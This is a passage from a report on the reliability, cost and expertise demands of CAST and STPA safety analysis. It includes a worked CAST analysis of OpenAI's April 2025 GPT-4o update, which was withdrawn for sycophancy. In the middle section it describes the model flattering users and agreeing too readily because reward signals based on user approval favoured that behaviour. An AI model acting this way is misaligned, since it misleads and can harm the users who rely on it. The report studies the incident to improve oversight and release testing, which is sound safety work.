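In their later paper, Hulme and colleagues report that the correlations with the expert analysis were weak to moderate, below 0.8. They also report that hits and correct rejections outnumbered misses and false alarms, but this is weak evidence of agreement. In the constructed case above, two analysts who agreed on nothing would still have 204 correct rejections against 34 misses and false alarms.

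Low agreement between analysts also limits their average accuracy, because analysts who give different answers can't all match one answer key. For a correlation like the MCC, the average score of a large group against any fixed standard cannot exceed the square root of the average agreement within the group, so agreement of 0.49 limits the average score to 0.70. This limit is approximate because 0.49 is a median, not an average, and the exact limit for a group of ten is a little higher. Even so, analysts who agreed no better than this could not have averaged 0.80 against any expert's answers.

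The validity result is hard to interpret because it depends on agreement with an expert analysis, which also involves judgment. Where a factor could reasonably belong in two places, the expert had to choose one, and a participant who chose the other would lose a hit without having misunderstood anything. The two studies also used the same procedure and may have drawn on the same workshops, so they should not count as independent confirmations that CAST performs moderately.

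### The parts of CAST that participants did not perform

The most important limitation is that participants were given a finished control structure and a finished list of causes, so they did not have to decide which organizations to include, who controlled whom, or what had contributed to the death. Hulme and colleagues supplied these to isolate the effect of the methods from differences in how people read an accident report. They write that agreement would have been lower if participants had drawn their own diagrams or had used the methods to investigate instead of only to analyse.

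They did not measure how much lower, but the direction seems right. If only one of two analysts had put the state's transport regulator on the diagram, every factor assigned to it would have counted as a disagreement. Without the list, an analyst who never asked how Uber supervised its drivers could not have assigned a supervision failure to anything.

The test also left out the later steps of CAST, in which analysts explain why a decision made sense to the person who took it, look for systemic factors across the whole structure, and write recommendations. These steps distinguish CAST most clearly from other ways of sorting causes. The study therefore measured how consistently people can sort known causes into known categories, which is a useful skill but a small part of an investigation.

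This makes Hulme and colleagues' advice seem too generous to CAST. They recommend that practitioners consider it because of its higher agreement between analysts, particularly if they work alone or in small teams. They also suggest that CAST may have done well because the control structure represented the system appropriately and the list of failure types was simple. If the higher agreement came from the ready-made diagram, a lone practitioner who has to draw one from scratch cannot expect the same benefit. The advice fits better where an organization already has an agreed diagram of its own controls and uses it for every incident.

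CAST exists to make investigators ask better questions, and two people may ask different good questions about the same accident. A defender of the method could therefore object to these tests. Hulme and colleagues partly concede this, noting that methods of this kind model how parts of a system interact, while the idea of reliability comes from sciences that measure a single variable. The objection has some force early in an investigation, when variety is useful. It has much less once a company spends money on the findings, because managers have good reason to doubt findings that depend heavily on which employee was free that week.

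### The participants' experience

The abstract of the reliability study describes the participants as "30 expert analysts". They were experienced professionals, and 24 had a master's degree, a doctorate or a similar qualification. But only two rated their expertise in CAST as medium or high before the training, compared with 18 for accident analysis in general and 20 for systems thinking. Twenty-two had little or no expertise in road safety.

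The results therefore describe safety professionals who are new to CAST and have had perhaps a couple of hours' instruction in it, since six hours of training covered all three methods. A few engineers sent on a short course by an AI company would be in much the same position, except that they would know their own system far better than the participants knew automated cars. Analysts with years of CAST experience might well agree more closely, but they might also develop firm habits of their own and agree less. Hulme and colleagues recommend repeating the test with highly trained analysts, a full day of training for each method, and accidents from other industries. Nobody seems to have published such a replication yet.

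### Teams and pooled results

Organizations usually investigate serious accidents in teams, while the workshop participants worked alone. Hulme and colleagues suspect that groups would produce more stable results, but they did not test this.

The closest evidence concerns a different method, Net-HARMS, which is used to predict risks from a network of tasks. Dallat, Salmon and Goode found in *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System* that it reached high validity when they pooled participants' analyses. But Hulme and colleagues, who include Salmon, warn that combining several unreliable analyses increases false alarms as well as hits.

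Both can be true, depending on how the team pools its answers. If three analysts each have an independent 60% chance of assigning a factor to the right mechanism, a team that keeps every suggestion will include the right mechanism 94% of the time, but will also collect slightly more than one wrong suggestion per factor. A team that keeps only mechanisms chosen by at least two analysts will have very few wrong ones, but will find the right one only 65% of the time. A team that discusses its differences might do better than either rule, or it might defer to its most senior member.

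A test of AcciMap suggests that analysts working in teams still disagree about organizational factors, which matter most for CAST. Hulme and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Igene, Johnson and Long in which three teams separately used AcciMap to analyse a healthcare accident. The teams were fairly consistent about the people and physical processes directly involved, but less consistent about upper-level organizational factors. They drew 15, 31 and 21 causal links. Hulme and colleagues did not break down their own CAST scores by level, so it is unclear whether CAST analysts also disagree most about management and regulators.

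### Tests of STPA

The same five researchers have also tested STPA, CAST's forward-looking counterpart. They asked participants to predict risks on two occasions, then compared each person's two attempts with each other to measure reliability and with a benchmark to measure validity. STPA users identified more risks than users of the other two methods tested, Net-HARMS and EAST-BL. But STPA's reliability and validity were again only weak to moderate, and the three methods did not differ significantly. The researchers did not measure agreement between different analysts, on which CAST did best.

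STPA did better in a smaller comparison. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) scored four methods against a benchmark analysis of an imaginary workplace. STPA had the highest hit rate and MCC. However, each of the four analysts used a different method, so the results can't separate the effect of the method from the analyst's skill.

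Accuracy can also be judged by whether analysts find real flaws that others missed. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) introduced its staff to STPA through six seminars, four workshops and a discussion forum. It reported that they learned the concepts without much difficulty and used STPA to find real flaws in instrumentation and control designs that teams using traditional methods had overlooked. This suggests that newly trained people can produce useful findings. If they had been scored against the earlier teams' analyses, however, these flaws would have counted as false alarms, which is a weakness of using a reference analysis as the benchmark. But a list of successes does not show how many supposed flaws turned out to be harmless, or whether another group of staff would have found the same ones.

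Some researchers have tried to make STPA more repeatable by giving analysts less freedom at the start. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* provides a standard control structure for software that adjusts itself while running, and steps for fitting that structure to a particular system. It also sets a minimum list of unsafe control actions and causes that every analyst must consider. The researchers found that following the steps organized their thinking and often led them to check details in the source documents. They expect this to improve repeatability, but testing it with several independent analysts was outside the scope of their work.

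## Why analysts draw different control structures: one AI incident modelled twice

The participants in the reliability workshops all worked from the same finished control structure. In a real investigation somebody has to draw one, and two careful people can draw it differently without either making a mistake. An incident at OpenAI shows how this happens. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. Analysts A and B below are imaginary, so their control structures are not evidence of how often real CAST analysts differ.

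### What OpenAI reported

OpenAI published two accounts in the week of the withdrawal. The earlier one, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. It did not mention who had tested the update or why anyone had approved it.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a much fuller account. The company trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

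The update then went through the usual checks. It did well on offline evaluations, which use prepared test questions, and in an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but none of the deployment tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between the good test results and the testers' impressions, and it launched the update.

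The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

### Two models of the same release

Analyst A works from these two accounts and models only the release process. A's control structure includes the training team, the evaluators and those who decided to launch, with the deployed model as the process they control. Analyst B includes all of this and adds user ratings as feedback, product goals, senior management and outside oversight. B also uses press reports, mainly the New York Times article *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), whose reporters interviewed more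 than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

| Controller | Whose model | Control actions | Feedback it received |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training team | A and B | Chooses and weights the reward signals, combines changes into one model | Results for each change; B adds user ratings |
| Evaluators | A and B | Test the model, block a launch over certain safety risks | The model's answers, A/B test results |
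| Launch decision-makers | A and B | Approve, withhold or withdraw the update | Test scores, A/B results, testers' impressions, reactions after release |
| Product managers | B | Set product goals, including how often users return | Usage figures |
| Senior management | B | Sets priorities, assigns people to problems | Managers' reports, emails from users |
| Outside authorities | B | Demand records, bring legal action | Company statements, press reports, complaints |

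Some of B's entries are guesses. For example, nothing public establishes what managers reported to senior management about this update.

A finds that the model did what its training rewarded, so nothing in it broke. The training team seems to have assumed that changes that helped separately would also help together. The evaluators had no sycophancy test for new releases. Yet OpenAI's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were already studying emotional reliance. The safety tests that could block a launch looked mostly for harm by malicious users. The decision-makers trusted the numbers over the testers.

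A therefore recommends testing every release for sycophancy, checking what combined changes do to the balance of reward signals, allowing behaviour problems to block a launch, and giving more weight to hands-on testers. OpenAI itself announced most of these changes, plus an early trial for volunteers.

B reaches all four and also concludes that the good A/B test result was weak evidence that the training had gone well. B's diagram has two arrows from users, one to the training team and one to the evaluators, that carry much the same information. The model was trained partly to earn users' approval, and OpenAI also judges A/B tests by approval, using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A could have concluded this too, since both facts are in OpenAI's longer account, but A's diagram doesn't show the overlap.

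Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT each day or week had become an important measure for OpenAI. Four employees told them that users in the A/B test were more likely to come back daily to the version that the company later released. B therefore finds that the launch decision-makers had both a commercial and a technical reason to believe the A/B result.

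B's finding about senior management is less well supported. In March, OpenAI's chief executive and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who felt ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had. The chief executive asked colleagues to look into them. At the time, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of psychological distress. B infers that warnings reached senior management but were not reflected in the release tests. But Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not establish whether anyone who approved the April update knew about the emails.

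B's model has the least detail on outside oversight. OpenAI's accounts mention no outside body with a say in the launch. Nearly fourteen months later, in June 2026, 42 state attorneys general subpoenaed the company for records on subjects including user retention, the treatment of minors and sycophancy, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026).

B adds four recommendations: judge updates by at least one measure that does not depend on users' approval, balance the return-rate goal with a measure of harm, pass users' worrying messages to the evaluators, and notify an outside authority of major changes in behaviour. A and B now share four of eight recommendations, which is only 50% agreement by a simple overlap measure, although they do not contradict each other anywhere.

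### Where the differences come from

Most of the difference between A and B comes from where each draws the system boundary. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023), in its guidance on STPA, limits the system to parts over which the organization has some control. *From Silos to Systems* (2024), which applies STPA to AI, similarly draws the boundary around the areas where designers, developers, engineers or automated agents could exercise some control.

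This rule leaves the attorneys general outside OpenAI's system, but it does not settle whether to include product goals. The company controls its goals but a release team does not, so the answer depends on which of them is doing the analysis. If an executive asks the release team to investigate itself, the executive's own decisions can drop out of the analysis without anyone breaking a rule. CAST analysts often look further up the control structure, as Leveson did when she examined the Dutch regulators after the Moerdijk explosion.

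Some published readings of the incident are narrower than A's. *M-CARE* (2026), which proposes writing up AI misbehaviour as clinical-style case reports, attributes the sycophancy to a feedback signal that overweighted immediate user satisfaction. It places the fault in what it calls the model's Core, not in the Shell, the standard ChatGPT setup around the model. It mentions the organization mainly for rolling back the update. This is a reasonable way to classify a fault in a model, but it can only lead to recommendations about training.

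The level of detail matters less often. More detail is worth adding where people inside one box disagreed or knew different things. A and B both use one box for the evaluators. If they had also drawn a single arrow from that box labelled "evaluation results", the diagram would have hidden the conflict between the A/B test and the expert testers. Splitting the box makes the conflict visible and leads to a recommendation about whom to believe. Separating the people who test mathematics from those who test coding would only make the diagram bigger.

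Analysts must also decide whether something is a controller or only a source of feedback. B treats users' ratings as feedback, but the training process turned those ratings directly into changes in the model, so a third analyst could call the users controllers who steered the model without realizing it. The choice mostly affects the diagram, because the obvious remedy in either case is for OpenAI to give the ratings less weight.

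The same choice matters much more for the expert testers. If they were controllers, the analyst should ask why they did not stop the launch, and if they only supplied feedback, why they had no power to stop it. OpenAI's account supports treating them as a source of feedback, since certain safety tests could block a launch but the company overrode the testers' impressions. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good.

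Access to evidence can change what an analyst finds. Someone who had read only OpenAI's earlier post could not have supported a finding about the testers or the launch decision. In the blog post *2nd May 2025*, Willison (2025) recalled calling that earlier post "relatively thin" and compared the longer account to a good postmortem of an outage. The longer account may also be incomplete. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing, but three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss that problem before the release.

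Both statements could be true if the discussion took place outside the formal testing, but they point to different remedies. If nobody had recognized the behaviour as sycophancy, the company mainly needed a better test. If a whole team had recognized it, the company already had the information and needed a way for that team to delay the launch. An outsider cannot determine which was the case, but an investigator inside OpenAI probably could in an afternoon by reading the messages.

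Hindsight can affect how analysts label the same evidence. MIT OpenCourseWare's notes on CAST list hindsight bias among the common traps in explaining accidents. An analyst who knows how the story ended may label the arrow from the testers "warning of sycophancy", which leads to the advice to listen to testers. According to OpenAI, the message was only that the model felt slightly off, and some testers were more concerned about its tone and style. The label "vague unease" leads to the more useful question of how often testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had had doubts about all of them, heeding every doubt would have blocked every update.

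Hindsight also partly explains why B includes the attorneys general. Their subpoena cannot have influenced a launch in 2025. A fair model would include only the powers they had at the time and the information that could have reached them.

Finally, the analysts may have different purposes. A wants to prevent another bad release and looks for things the release team can change soon. Tech Times reports that the attorneys general appear to be testing whether trained flattery counts as deceiving consumers. An investigator working for them would probably care more about retention goals and advertising than about the weights of reward signals. Purpose changes recommendations mainly by influencing where the analyst sets the boundary and which records they ask for.

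### Whether disagreement is a defect

Hulme and colleagues think disagreement is a defect. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* argues that a company using an unreliable method may miss effective measures or, at worst, adopt dangerous ones because of a misleading analysis. Their warning that pooling unreliable analyses adds noise follows from the same view. CAST's origins give them some support. Leveson called for a "less subjective understanding" of why accidents occur in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, so defenders of CAST cannot simply reply that consistency was never a goal.

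Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*. They applied STPA and two related methods, though not CAST, to a coding agent at a generic AI company. They expect other analysts to draw different control structures from the same sources, and regard this as normal for such methods. They think the methods should make an analyst's judgements open to inspection, not eliminate them. A control structure deliberately leaves out most of an organization, so on this view it should be judged by whether it helps people find something worth fixing. Analysts may find more problems using two diagrams with different omissions than using either alone.

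The OpenAI example supports the first group's view on spending. A company that hired A would build tests, while one that hired B might also change its product goals, which is a much bigger commitment. Nobody can rerun the incident to compare the two investments, but later events offer some clues. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the main lesson OpenAI drew was that it urgently needed sycophancy tests. Its chief executive acknowledged that the version it had restored was also too flattering. In August 2025 the company released GPT-5, which was less validating and which experts considered safer. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

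A can fairly cite GPT-5 as a sign that better training and testing work even when commercial pressure continues, while B can cite the October memo as a sign that the pressure A left out persisted. B seems to have the better case for a company that expects to keep releasing updates, because the pressure to please users could cause a problem other than sycophancy that nobody has a test for yet. But B's case depends on reporting that was not available in May 2025.

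The example gives less support to the worry about noise. Pooling the two analyses produces eight recommendations, and two of them, on outside notification and users' messages, are poorly supported. Both came from B alone, and both are weak because evidence is missing, not because two people worked on the problem. A reviewer could easily mark these two as uncertain, but checking a hundred recommendations from ten analysts would take serious effort. Pooling also would not have helped if A and B had both relied only on OpenAI's accounts, because they would have agreed that nobody flagged sycophancy in testing.

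Usefulness is also an unreliable standard, because it depends on who is using the model. Senior managers may find A's analysis more useful precisely because it requires no action from them. Some uses of a diagram also require people to agree on it. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends control structure diagrams to give decision-makers a consistent picture of a system, especially when an incident forces them to act quickly. If the safety team and the product team bring different diagrams to an incident meeting, they will lose time working out which boxes correspond.

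Carlucci and colleagues are therefore right that variation is normal, but it is reassuring only when readers can see where it came from. A difference in scope does little harm if the report states the scope. Otherwise, readers will assume that whatever the analyst left out did not matter, which can mislead a company as badly as an error can. Contradictions about facts are always defects, and someone has to resolve them.

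### Modelling rules

Some of the variation disappears if analysts follow the same drawing rules. *Modelling Multiple Levels of Abstraction in Hierarchical Control Structures* (Rejzek, Björnsdóttir and Krauss, 2017) proposed such rules for STPA. It distinguishes the model, which contains every controller and connection, from a view, which is one diagram of part of the model. Analysts can then draw several diagrams of the same system without claiming that any is complete, as a transport company publishes several maps of one network.

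Rejzek and colleagues identified 12 rules for combining views. For example, the same controller may appear on several diagrams, a diagram may omit some of its control actions, and every element must appear on at least one diagram. They found another 22 rules and consistency checks for moving between levels of detail. In one of these, they allow feedback to go to more than one controller only if one of the controllers is part of the other. An analyst could use this idea to split OpenAI's evaluators into expert testers and A/B test staff while recording that both belong to evaluation.

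Under these rules, most of A's model is a smaller view of B's. The two diagrams can coexist, and the analysts disagree only about which view an investigation needs. However, Rejzek and colleagues warn that people who work on separate diagrams may lose sight of the whole, and that keeping the diagrams consistent requires software.

Rules can also require analysts to start from a common template. Rejzek and colleagues reproduce a general control structure of Leveson's that runs from the legislature through regulators, courts, insurers and company management down to the operating process, with one side for development and another for operation. If A had started from this template and written a reason for removing each box, readers would at least have known that A had left out company management. But if a template omits something, every analyst who uses it may omit it too. Leveson's includes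 user associations and problem reports but has no obvious place for millions of individual users whose clicks retrain the product, so a template for AI companies would need to add one.

### Separate drafts and recorded decisions

Hulme and colleagues suggest testing two kinds of teamwork, one in which people cooperate throughout and one in which they check one another's work independently. Analysts have good reason to draft control structures separately first, because once one person has sketched a diagram on a whiteboard, everyone else tends to correct it and few ask what is missing. Two analysts who draft alone and then compare drafts can sort their differences by kind, as in this example for A and B.

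| Difference between the drafts | Kind | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| A writes "reward signal" and B writes "user ratings" | Wording | Use one entry that covers the ratings and how training used them |
| B includes product goals and A does not | Boundary | Decide whether to include them, and record who decided and why |
| A writes that nobody flagged sycophancy and B writes that a team discussed it | Fact | Read the test reports and Slack messages |
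| B thinks the return-rate goal influenced the launch and A is not convinced | Judgement | Interview the decision-makers, and report both views if doubt remains |

Only the factual difference necessarily has a right answer. If analysts vote on it or settle it by seniority, they lose the main benefit of having worked separately. Someone other than the managers whose decisions are in question should make the final decision about the boundary. Otherwise a company could remove its most uncomfortable findings during reconciliation, and the agreed diagram would look more authoritative than either draft.

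Carlucci and colleagues show how to record such decisions. They end their system at the edge of the company because including society would have made the analysis too diffuse, and they list the public source behind each control they assumed. In one of their methods, they first build a model from published frameworks and regulations and mark what is missing instead of guessing. For instance, they found a named controller who could expand an AI system's deployment but none who could restrict it. They present this as a gap in the public record, because the company may have such a controller without saying so. They then check the resulting requirements against other evidence and label each one evidenced, violated or unknown.

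The same labels would improve B's analysis considerably. OpenAI's account is evidence that testers' doubts reached the people who decided to launch. B would have to mark as unknown whether anyone had considered how product goals might distort that decision, along with most of the claims about outside authorities. Readers could then see which recommendations rest on evidence and which depend on an inquiry that hasn't happened yet.

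No published study has tested any of these remedies with CAST. Separate drafts also take nearly twice the analysts' time, plus time to reconcile them. A company that releases updates every few weeks could hardly do this for every incident, but it could reserve the second draft for serious incidents and ask a single analyst to record boundary decisions for the rest.

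## Reported time and expertise

Nobody seems to have published how long a full CAST analysis takes in an AI company, whether with one draft of the control structure or two. Figures from elsewhere are mostly for STPA, and they measure different things. A company that adopts CAST has to spend time learning the method, gathering evidence and interviewing people, building the model, and reviewing the findings and agreeing on recommendations. Most reported figures cover only one or two of these four activities.

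### From one hour to a master's thesis

The shortest reported times are from the one-hour workshop analyses in *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*. The analysts were given the diagram and factors, so the hour covers only part of the modelling and is a poor guide to how long an incident investigation would take.

Some CAST analyses are very long. *Causal Analysis Based on Systems Theory (CAST) in Complex Systems* (2024) takes 50 pages to analyse the crash of Delta Air Lines Flight 191, and Leveson's Moerdijk analysis is longer still. Braden Brower's MIT master's thesis, *Destructive Behaviors in Naval Shipyards*, applies CAST to the overhaul of the aircraft carrier USS George Washington, where the losses were suicides and substance abuse among sailors. Length indicates how much an analyst covered but doesn't measure the hours spent. Brower's thesis also had to satisfy examiners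 and used system dynamics alongside CAST, so not all the work behind it was for the CAST analysis.

The more useful figures lie between these extremes, but they come from STPA at Google. *STPA for program management* (Ram and Holthaus, 2025) describes an analysis of a Google programme that selects generative AI training material for the company's staff. Two facilitators and the programme's owner spent about an hour a week on it for about four months, or roughly 50 hours in total. Three people meeting for an hour a week would reach 50 hours in about 17 weeks, so the total seems to include everyone's time in the meetings and very little work outside them.

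That effort produced a control structure of about five boxes and some practical advice, such as giving leaders better status updates to strengthen their support. Ram and Holthaus call the analysis accurate but not exhaustive. The case was also easier than an accident would be, because there was no past event to reconstruct and the person who knew the programme best was in every meeting.

An earlier pilot at Google took much longer. Falzone and Thomas reported it in *STPA at Google* (2021), and *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites it as evidence that the method need not be expensive. Two engineers worked part-time for five months and found several defects, and fixing them earlier would likely have prevented at least four major incidents. The engineers' combined time would be about 350 hours if part-time meant one day a week each, and nearly 900 if it meant half-time.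 Colleagues presumably also spent time explaining the system and repairing the defects.

Even 900 hours would be worthwhile if the work prevented four major outages. However, the claim about prevention was made after the incidents, when it is easier to see which defects mattered. It also doesn't show how many of the other defects would have caused harm.

*The Evolution of SRE at Google*, by Tim Falzone and Ben Treynor Sloss (published by USENIX), gives a lower but vaguer figure of "engineer-weeks of work per analysis" for some of Google's most complex systems. (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping large online services running.) It reports that the analyses found hundreds of scenarios that could lead to trouble. Google's analysts may have become faster with practice, but "engineer-weeks" could mean two weeks or ten. The figure also appears to exclude repairs, which Google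 handled partly through quick fixes and partly through its normal engineering plans. Google also uses CAST on past incidents, but its overview gives no hours for that work.

Leveson makes the strongest claim about cost, telling an engineering audience in *A New Approach to Engineering for Safety and Security* that a systems approach allows methods that are "orders of magnitude less expensive". The claim covers a whole family of analysis and engineering methods, so it can't be turned into a figure for CAST. The most direct comparison of CAST with other accident analysis methods found that CAST took longer.

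### Twice as long as two other methods

Underwood and Waterson (2013), in *Systems thinking, the Swiss Cheese Model and accident analysis*, analysed the 2007 train derailment at Grayrigg in northern England with three methods: CAST, AcciMap and the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) model, which treats an accident as the result of holes lining up in several layers of defence. CAST took approximately twice as long as either of the others. Underwood and Waterson attributed the difference to CAST's larger number of steps and its need for more information about who was responsible for what.

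Underwood and Waterson give only the ratio, not the hours. Underwood did both the CAST and ATSB analyses, so differences between analysts can't explain the gap between those two, although whichever he did second would have gone faster. Waterson did the AcciMap. Both researchers already knew all three methods, so the ratio doesn't reflect time spent learning them. They also worked from the finished report of Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch, ignored events after the derailment, and skipped CAST's last step, the recommendations.

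The doubling therefore applies to reading and modelling, so a whole investigation would grow by less. If a team spends 100 hours collecting evidence and 20 hours analysing it, doubling the analysis raises the total from 120 hours to 140, or by 17%. The real increase would probably be somewhat larger, because CAST also requires evidence that other methods do not. The Grayrigg report, for example, contained too little information for Underwood and Waterson to tell whether years of reorganization at Network Rail, which ran the tracks, had made an accident more likely. They also had to merge several levels of its management into one box. A live investigation could have filled these gaps, but only with more interviews and records.

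Some of the extra time goes into examining the organization. Underwood and Waterson thought AcciMap would have taken about as long as CAST if they had added its two companion diagrams, which show who was involved and how information passed between them. They rated all three methods as "resource intensive to learn and use", and suggested that CAST might suit researchers better than practitioners, who are under more pressure to finish. Salmon, Cornelissen and Trotter (2012), in *Systems-based accident analysis methods*, had also compared STAMP with AcciMap and a third method, and recommended a modified AcciMap for future work.

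### Gathering evidence and interviewing

*Best Practices and Lessons Learned Applying CAST* (Palyok, 2024) describes work that the desk studies leave out. Palyok manages safety systems engineering at American Airlines, where preparation for a CAST analysis starts well before the analysis itself. The team collects manuals and job cards, identifies stakeholders, and holds a call to explain the process. Then it visits the site to see how the work differs from what the manuals and training describe, and interviews the people who do it. Palyok does not say how many hours these stages take, but they clearly involve many people besides the analyst.

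The team draws the control structure with the people it interviews, and Palyok says partnership with the union is imperative. This is sensible, since mechanics know who really gives them instructions. It also makes interviewing and modelling overlap, so even a careful timesheet would not cleanly separate the time spent on each.

Wong and Pawlicki report in *Implementing CAST in Health Care* that a conventional root cause analysis in a hospital takes 20 to 90 person-hours. They list this among the obstacles to CAST, along with hospital staff's lack of time for training and lack of any background in engineering or safety. A hospital using CAST would still have to do most of the same interviews and would also have to ask CAST's additional questions, so its total would probably be near the top of that range or above it.

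Investigators at an AI company have no hangar or hospital ward to visit, and they can retrieve logs, test results and chat messages in minutes, though reading them may take days. Interviews are likely to be slower, particularly with senior people. In the GPT-4o case, for example, investigators would have had to interview each person who approved the launch to learn how they weighed the evidence.

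### How the modelling grows

The work grows with the number of controllers in the control structure. A CAST analyst answers four questions about each controller, covering its responsibilities, unsafe actions, beliefs and context, and has to support each answer with evidence. An analysis with five controllers needs 20 answers, and one with 20 controllers needs 80.

This assumes one unsafe action per controller. A controller may have several, and the analyst must answer the last two questions separately for each. For a controller with three unsafe actions, the analyst must give eight answers instead of four.

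| Controllers examined | Answers with one unsafe action each | Answers with three unsafe actions each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 40 |
| 20 | 80 | 160 |
| 39 | 156 | 312 |

If an answer takes an hour on average, the range in the first two rows is from half a working week to a full month. The hour is an assumption, and actual times vary widely. It may take five minutes to find out which tests a model passed and two weeks, mostly spent on scheduling, to find out what a vice-president believed about them. Comparing controllers with each other adds more work because the number of pairs grows quickly, from 10 for five controllers to 190 for 20, although most pairs in a real organization never deal with each other.

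The last row gives the size of a general control structure that Wong and Pawlicki describe for radiotherapy. It has 39 controllers, about 100 control actions and about 100 feedback links, or roughly five arrows to draw and check per controller. No single incident would involve all of these controllers and links. Holthaus reports in *Teaching a new way to prevent outages at Google* that a typical STPA diagram at Google has 10 to 15 boxes, and that one with only four was enough to show that a controller lacked feedback it needed to make decisions.

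A small diagram can be worth drawing, but its value depends on which boxes the analyst leaves out. A team short of time will be tempted to drop senior management and outside bodies, because answers about them are the hardest to get. Leaving them out would save many hours but remove much of the reason for using CAST.

### Reviewing findings and agreeing on recommendations

The effort needed to agree on recommendations is the least well documented, because both the workshop study and the Grayrigg comparison left recommendations out. Underwood and Waterson reviewed each other's analyses and discussed disagreements until they reached consensus, but two researchers can agree on a diagram without agreeing on who will pay for changes.

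At American Airlines, analysts brief leadership using a version of the control structure that separates equipment, the people who do the work and the people who make decisions. The business is then responsible for the recommendations, while Palyok's team tracks their progress on a separate board. The airline later uses safety reports and flight data to check whether the changes worked, so some of the effort continues long after the analysis ends.

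Palyok also lists reactions the team has to manage. People ask for the root cause, demand immediate action, point out that an employee still failed to follow procedure, or say they could have learned the same thing without CAST. The last objection is sometimes fair, as at Moerdijk, where the Dutch Safety Board had reached similar recommendations without CAST. An analyst needs time to show what the method added, and may occasionally have to admit that it added little.

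### Learning the method

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* estimates that someone who works in system safety could learn STPA adequately within a few weeks, through training or self-study. This is plausible, but the estimate does not cover CAST. Many engineers who would investigate an incident at an AI company have also never worked in system safety.

Google's experience suggests that courses alone produce few working analysts. Google began teaching STPA in 2021 with a class of 40. According to Holthaus, examples from other industries, such as the loss of the Mars Polar Lander, interested Google's engineers but seemed irrelevant to their own software. The trainers then built a two-day workshop on control structures alone. Choosing the right level of abstraction was very hard to teach in that time, and each of the seven participants brought a different system, which the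 instructors had to understand before they could give useful feedback.

A later three-day workshop covered the whole method. Registration filled within days, but only about half of the registrants came. Most attendees enjoyed it but never tried STPA on their own system. Google responded by offering 30- and 60-minute tutorials to find the most motivated people, and began building a recorded course with homework that would get participants started on a real analysis.

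Training each active analyst can therefore take several times as much staff time as sending one person on a course. If ten engineers attend a three-day course and two go on to do an analysis, the company has spent 15 working days per active analyst, not counting the instructors' time. Holthaus acknowledges that new analysts also need guidance from somebody experienced, and the first AI company to adopt CAST might have to hire that person from outside.

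CAST may be easier to learn than STPA in one respect, because students have a real incident to study. But they also have to learn to interview colleagues who may fear blame and to guard against hindsight bias, both of which an STPA course can mostly skip.

### The skills an analysis needs

Facilitation matters more in CAST than one would expect from its diagrams. Ram and Holthaus's project had two facilitators for one programme owner, and Palyok advises interviewers not to pretend to know other people's jobs. Someone who corrects every witness would be a poor choice to lead an analysis, even if they are a brilliant engineer.

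Knowledge of human factors helps an analyst explain why a decision made sense at the time, but it does not make classification easy. Underwood and Waterson, both human factors researchers, sometimes struggled to distinguish the reason for an unsafe decision from its context.

Somebody on the team also has to know the system well. At Moerdijk, Leveson could rely on the Dutch investigators for the chemistry. In an AI company, a CAST specialist would need a colleague who understands training, evaluation and release. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* similarly proposes a pilot in which one or two analysts question various people with detailed knowledge of the system.

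Analyzing organizational causes requires access to managers as well as skill. A junior engineer may be able to read every log but have no way to ask an executive why a launch date could not be changed. A sensible minimum is probably two people, one who knows CAST and one who knows the system, with a senior sponsor who can get them interviews.

For an incident with about a dozen controllers, such a team might need between 50 and several hundred person-hours, including interviewees' time. This is a guess based on STPA at Google and root cause analysis in hospitals, so it could easily be wrong. A company that had already analysed the same system with STPA should need less time because it could reuse the control structure.

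A trial would provide much better information. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* recommends that companies record the cost of an STPA pilot and compare it with the new problems the pilot finds. Companies could do the same with CAST. They should log interviews, modelling, review and training separately, and run at least two analyses, because analysts will do most of their learning during the first.

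## Interviews and surveys of safety practitioners

Safety professionals outside AI give many reasons besides lack of time for not using methods like CAST. The most detailed evidence is in Underwood and Waterson's *Systemic accident analysis* (2013), for which they interviewed 42 people in ten countries. Seventeen of them worked in health and safety, ten specialized in human factors, nine investigated accidents full-time, and the other six were researchers. Between them they had worked in 25 industries, including rail, aviation, shipping, healthcare and nuclear power.

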